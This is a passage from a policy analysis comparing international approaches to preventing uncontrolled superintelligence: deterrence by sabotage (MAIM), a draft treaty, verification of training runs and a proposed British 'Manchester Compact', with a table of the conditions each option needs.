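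Under the ordinary law of treaties, an agreement cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. The draft treaty would still allow attacks on states outside it, including a former member that had withdrawn after giving the required year's notice. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, which followed its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its authority covers every UN member. A coalition that bombed an outsider without the council's approval would face the same legal objections as a single state, though it might have better evidence and more support.

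Outsiders would have some reasons to join the coalition. Members could keep using today's AI on monitored chips, and the coalition might offer them security and access to computing. The two leading powers would also give up superintelligence, whereas the recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Executive Council could amend the coalition's treaty without the other members' consent. Before joining, a country such as India or France would probably want a seat on the council, or at least an independent body to review attacks.

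Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, including hotlines between Washington and Beijing.

### Whether the threat of sabotage brings inspectors in

MAIM's proponents argue that the threat of sabotage creates the missing political will, because governments will accept inspectors to avoid attack. Iraq offers some support for this, since it readmitted UN weapons inspectors in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. But the United States and its allies invaded four months later anyway, which gives other governments less reason to comply. Iraq was also far weaker than China or the United States, so they may not respond to threats as it did.

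MIRI objects that a state would need inspections to make the threat that is supposed to win them. This circularity is real but only partial, because satellites can already find the largest data centres. A threat against those could win a first, limited inspection, and the results could support a more precise red line. This might work for large training runs, but it would work much less well for an intelligence recursion running on smaller sites that nobody had identified.

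A more serious difficulty is that an inspector's report can show a saboteur what to attack. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that access which shows compliance can also expose weaknesses for an enemy to exploit later. A monitor checking a training run might want to know how the chips connect, how heavily they run, and how much data passes between them, and a saboteur would want the same information.

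Under MAIM, the inspecting state has already said that it may attack. That threat gives the rival a reason to admit inspectors, but also to keep them away from anything useful to an attacker. Iraq had reason to distrust inspectors too, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used earlier UN inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A promise not to attack, like Mazarr's, would make inspection less dangerous to accept, but it would also withdraw the threat.

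Daley thinks that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring. This helps the proponents, because a credible threat of sabotage would make that advantage less certain and so make monitoring more attractive. But the threat would have to be credible before the inspectors arrived, and it would have to convince a state whose lead in AI was also improving its defences.

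### Verification at the end of 2026

Daley examines a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it. Both countries could keep training, with some warning of what the other was building.

Even agreed enforcement could fail if states disagree about how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

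Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests also pointed out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge cavern. The method worked in principle, but nobody knew how practical it was. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to argue similarly, presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it.

These problems reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI worsens this cycle, because a program that can detect a hidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records.

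Daley would have both sides test monitoring systems together before they negotiate, to find out what the systems detect and what information they leak. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley also wants graduated penalties for violations, such as extra inspections or loss of market access. Checks would take place during training, since a warning is of little use once the developer has finished and copied the model.

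Nuclear inspectors have much better tools. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, say no comparable measurement can show in advance what harm an AI system might do.

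Monitors can count chips and measure electricity, so a limit on large training runs is easier to check than a limit on what AI models can do. NIPP, an American defence think tank, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons do not suit competition over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is weaker against an agreement that counts chips, but such an agreement still limits only the resources that go into a model, not the model's abilities.

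The easier kind of verification, checking only for new training, is also becoming less adequate. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. By September 2026 OpenAI had its research intern. If finished models can do AI research, inspectors also have to check what else the chips are computing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

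Arms control in general is in poor condition. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Research on AI verification continues, and in April about 60 arms-control specialists and students spent two days looking for lessons in data on past agreements. In *Trust but Quantify*, which came out of that event, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) ask how to measure the intensity of verification. This is useful groundwork but still a long way from an inspection regime.

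### The Manchester Compact

Governments have begun to ask for international oversight without making threats. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Some countries without large cyber forces have other leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips.

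On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
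- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, which is close to MAIM's red line. The reporting and independent checks could give other governments earlier warning of such self-improvement than their spies would. The announcement does not propose limits on training or say what would happen to a state that refused to take part. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

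The first aim is also currently unachievable. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter from AISI's directors to Burnham saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The compact could still make failures more visible and would not require any government to trust a rival's promise about attacks.

### What each option needs to be true

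The table orders the options by how much they depend on other governments and on favourable facts, from least to most. Options that depend less on these may also achieve less.

| Option | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Defences improve as fast as attacks, and no rival gains a decisive lead before the United States can counter it. |
| Resilient Equilibrium | AI advances gradually, both governments believe this, and each can follow the other's progress even if facilities are hidden. |
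| Manchester Compact | The leading states and companies accept common standards and report honestly, and researchers find reliable ways to control stronger AI. |
| Declaring large training runs | Neither side expects a lasting lead, large runs remain a good sign of progress, and monitors learn little else. |
| MAIM | States can detect a recursion in time, reach enough of the project and dare to attack, and the rival would rather stop than risk it. |
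| Draft treaty | The United States and China both fear superintelligence enough to give it up, inspectors can track chips and research, and members will enforce the limits against each other and outsiders. |

The order of the last two is debatable. MAIM needs less agreement than the treaty, but its conditions conflict. The more a rival believes the threat, the more reason it has to hide and harden its project, which makes the project harder to monitor and sabotage. The treaty's conditions support one another, because two governments that feared superintelligence would have good reason to admit inspectors and enforce the limits.
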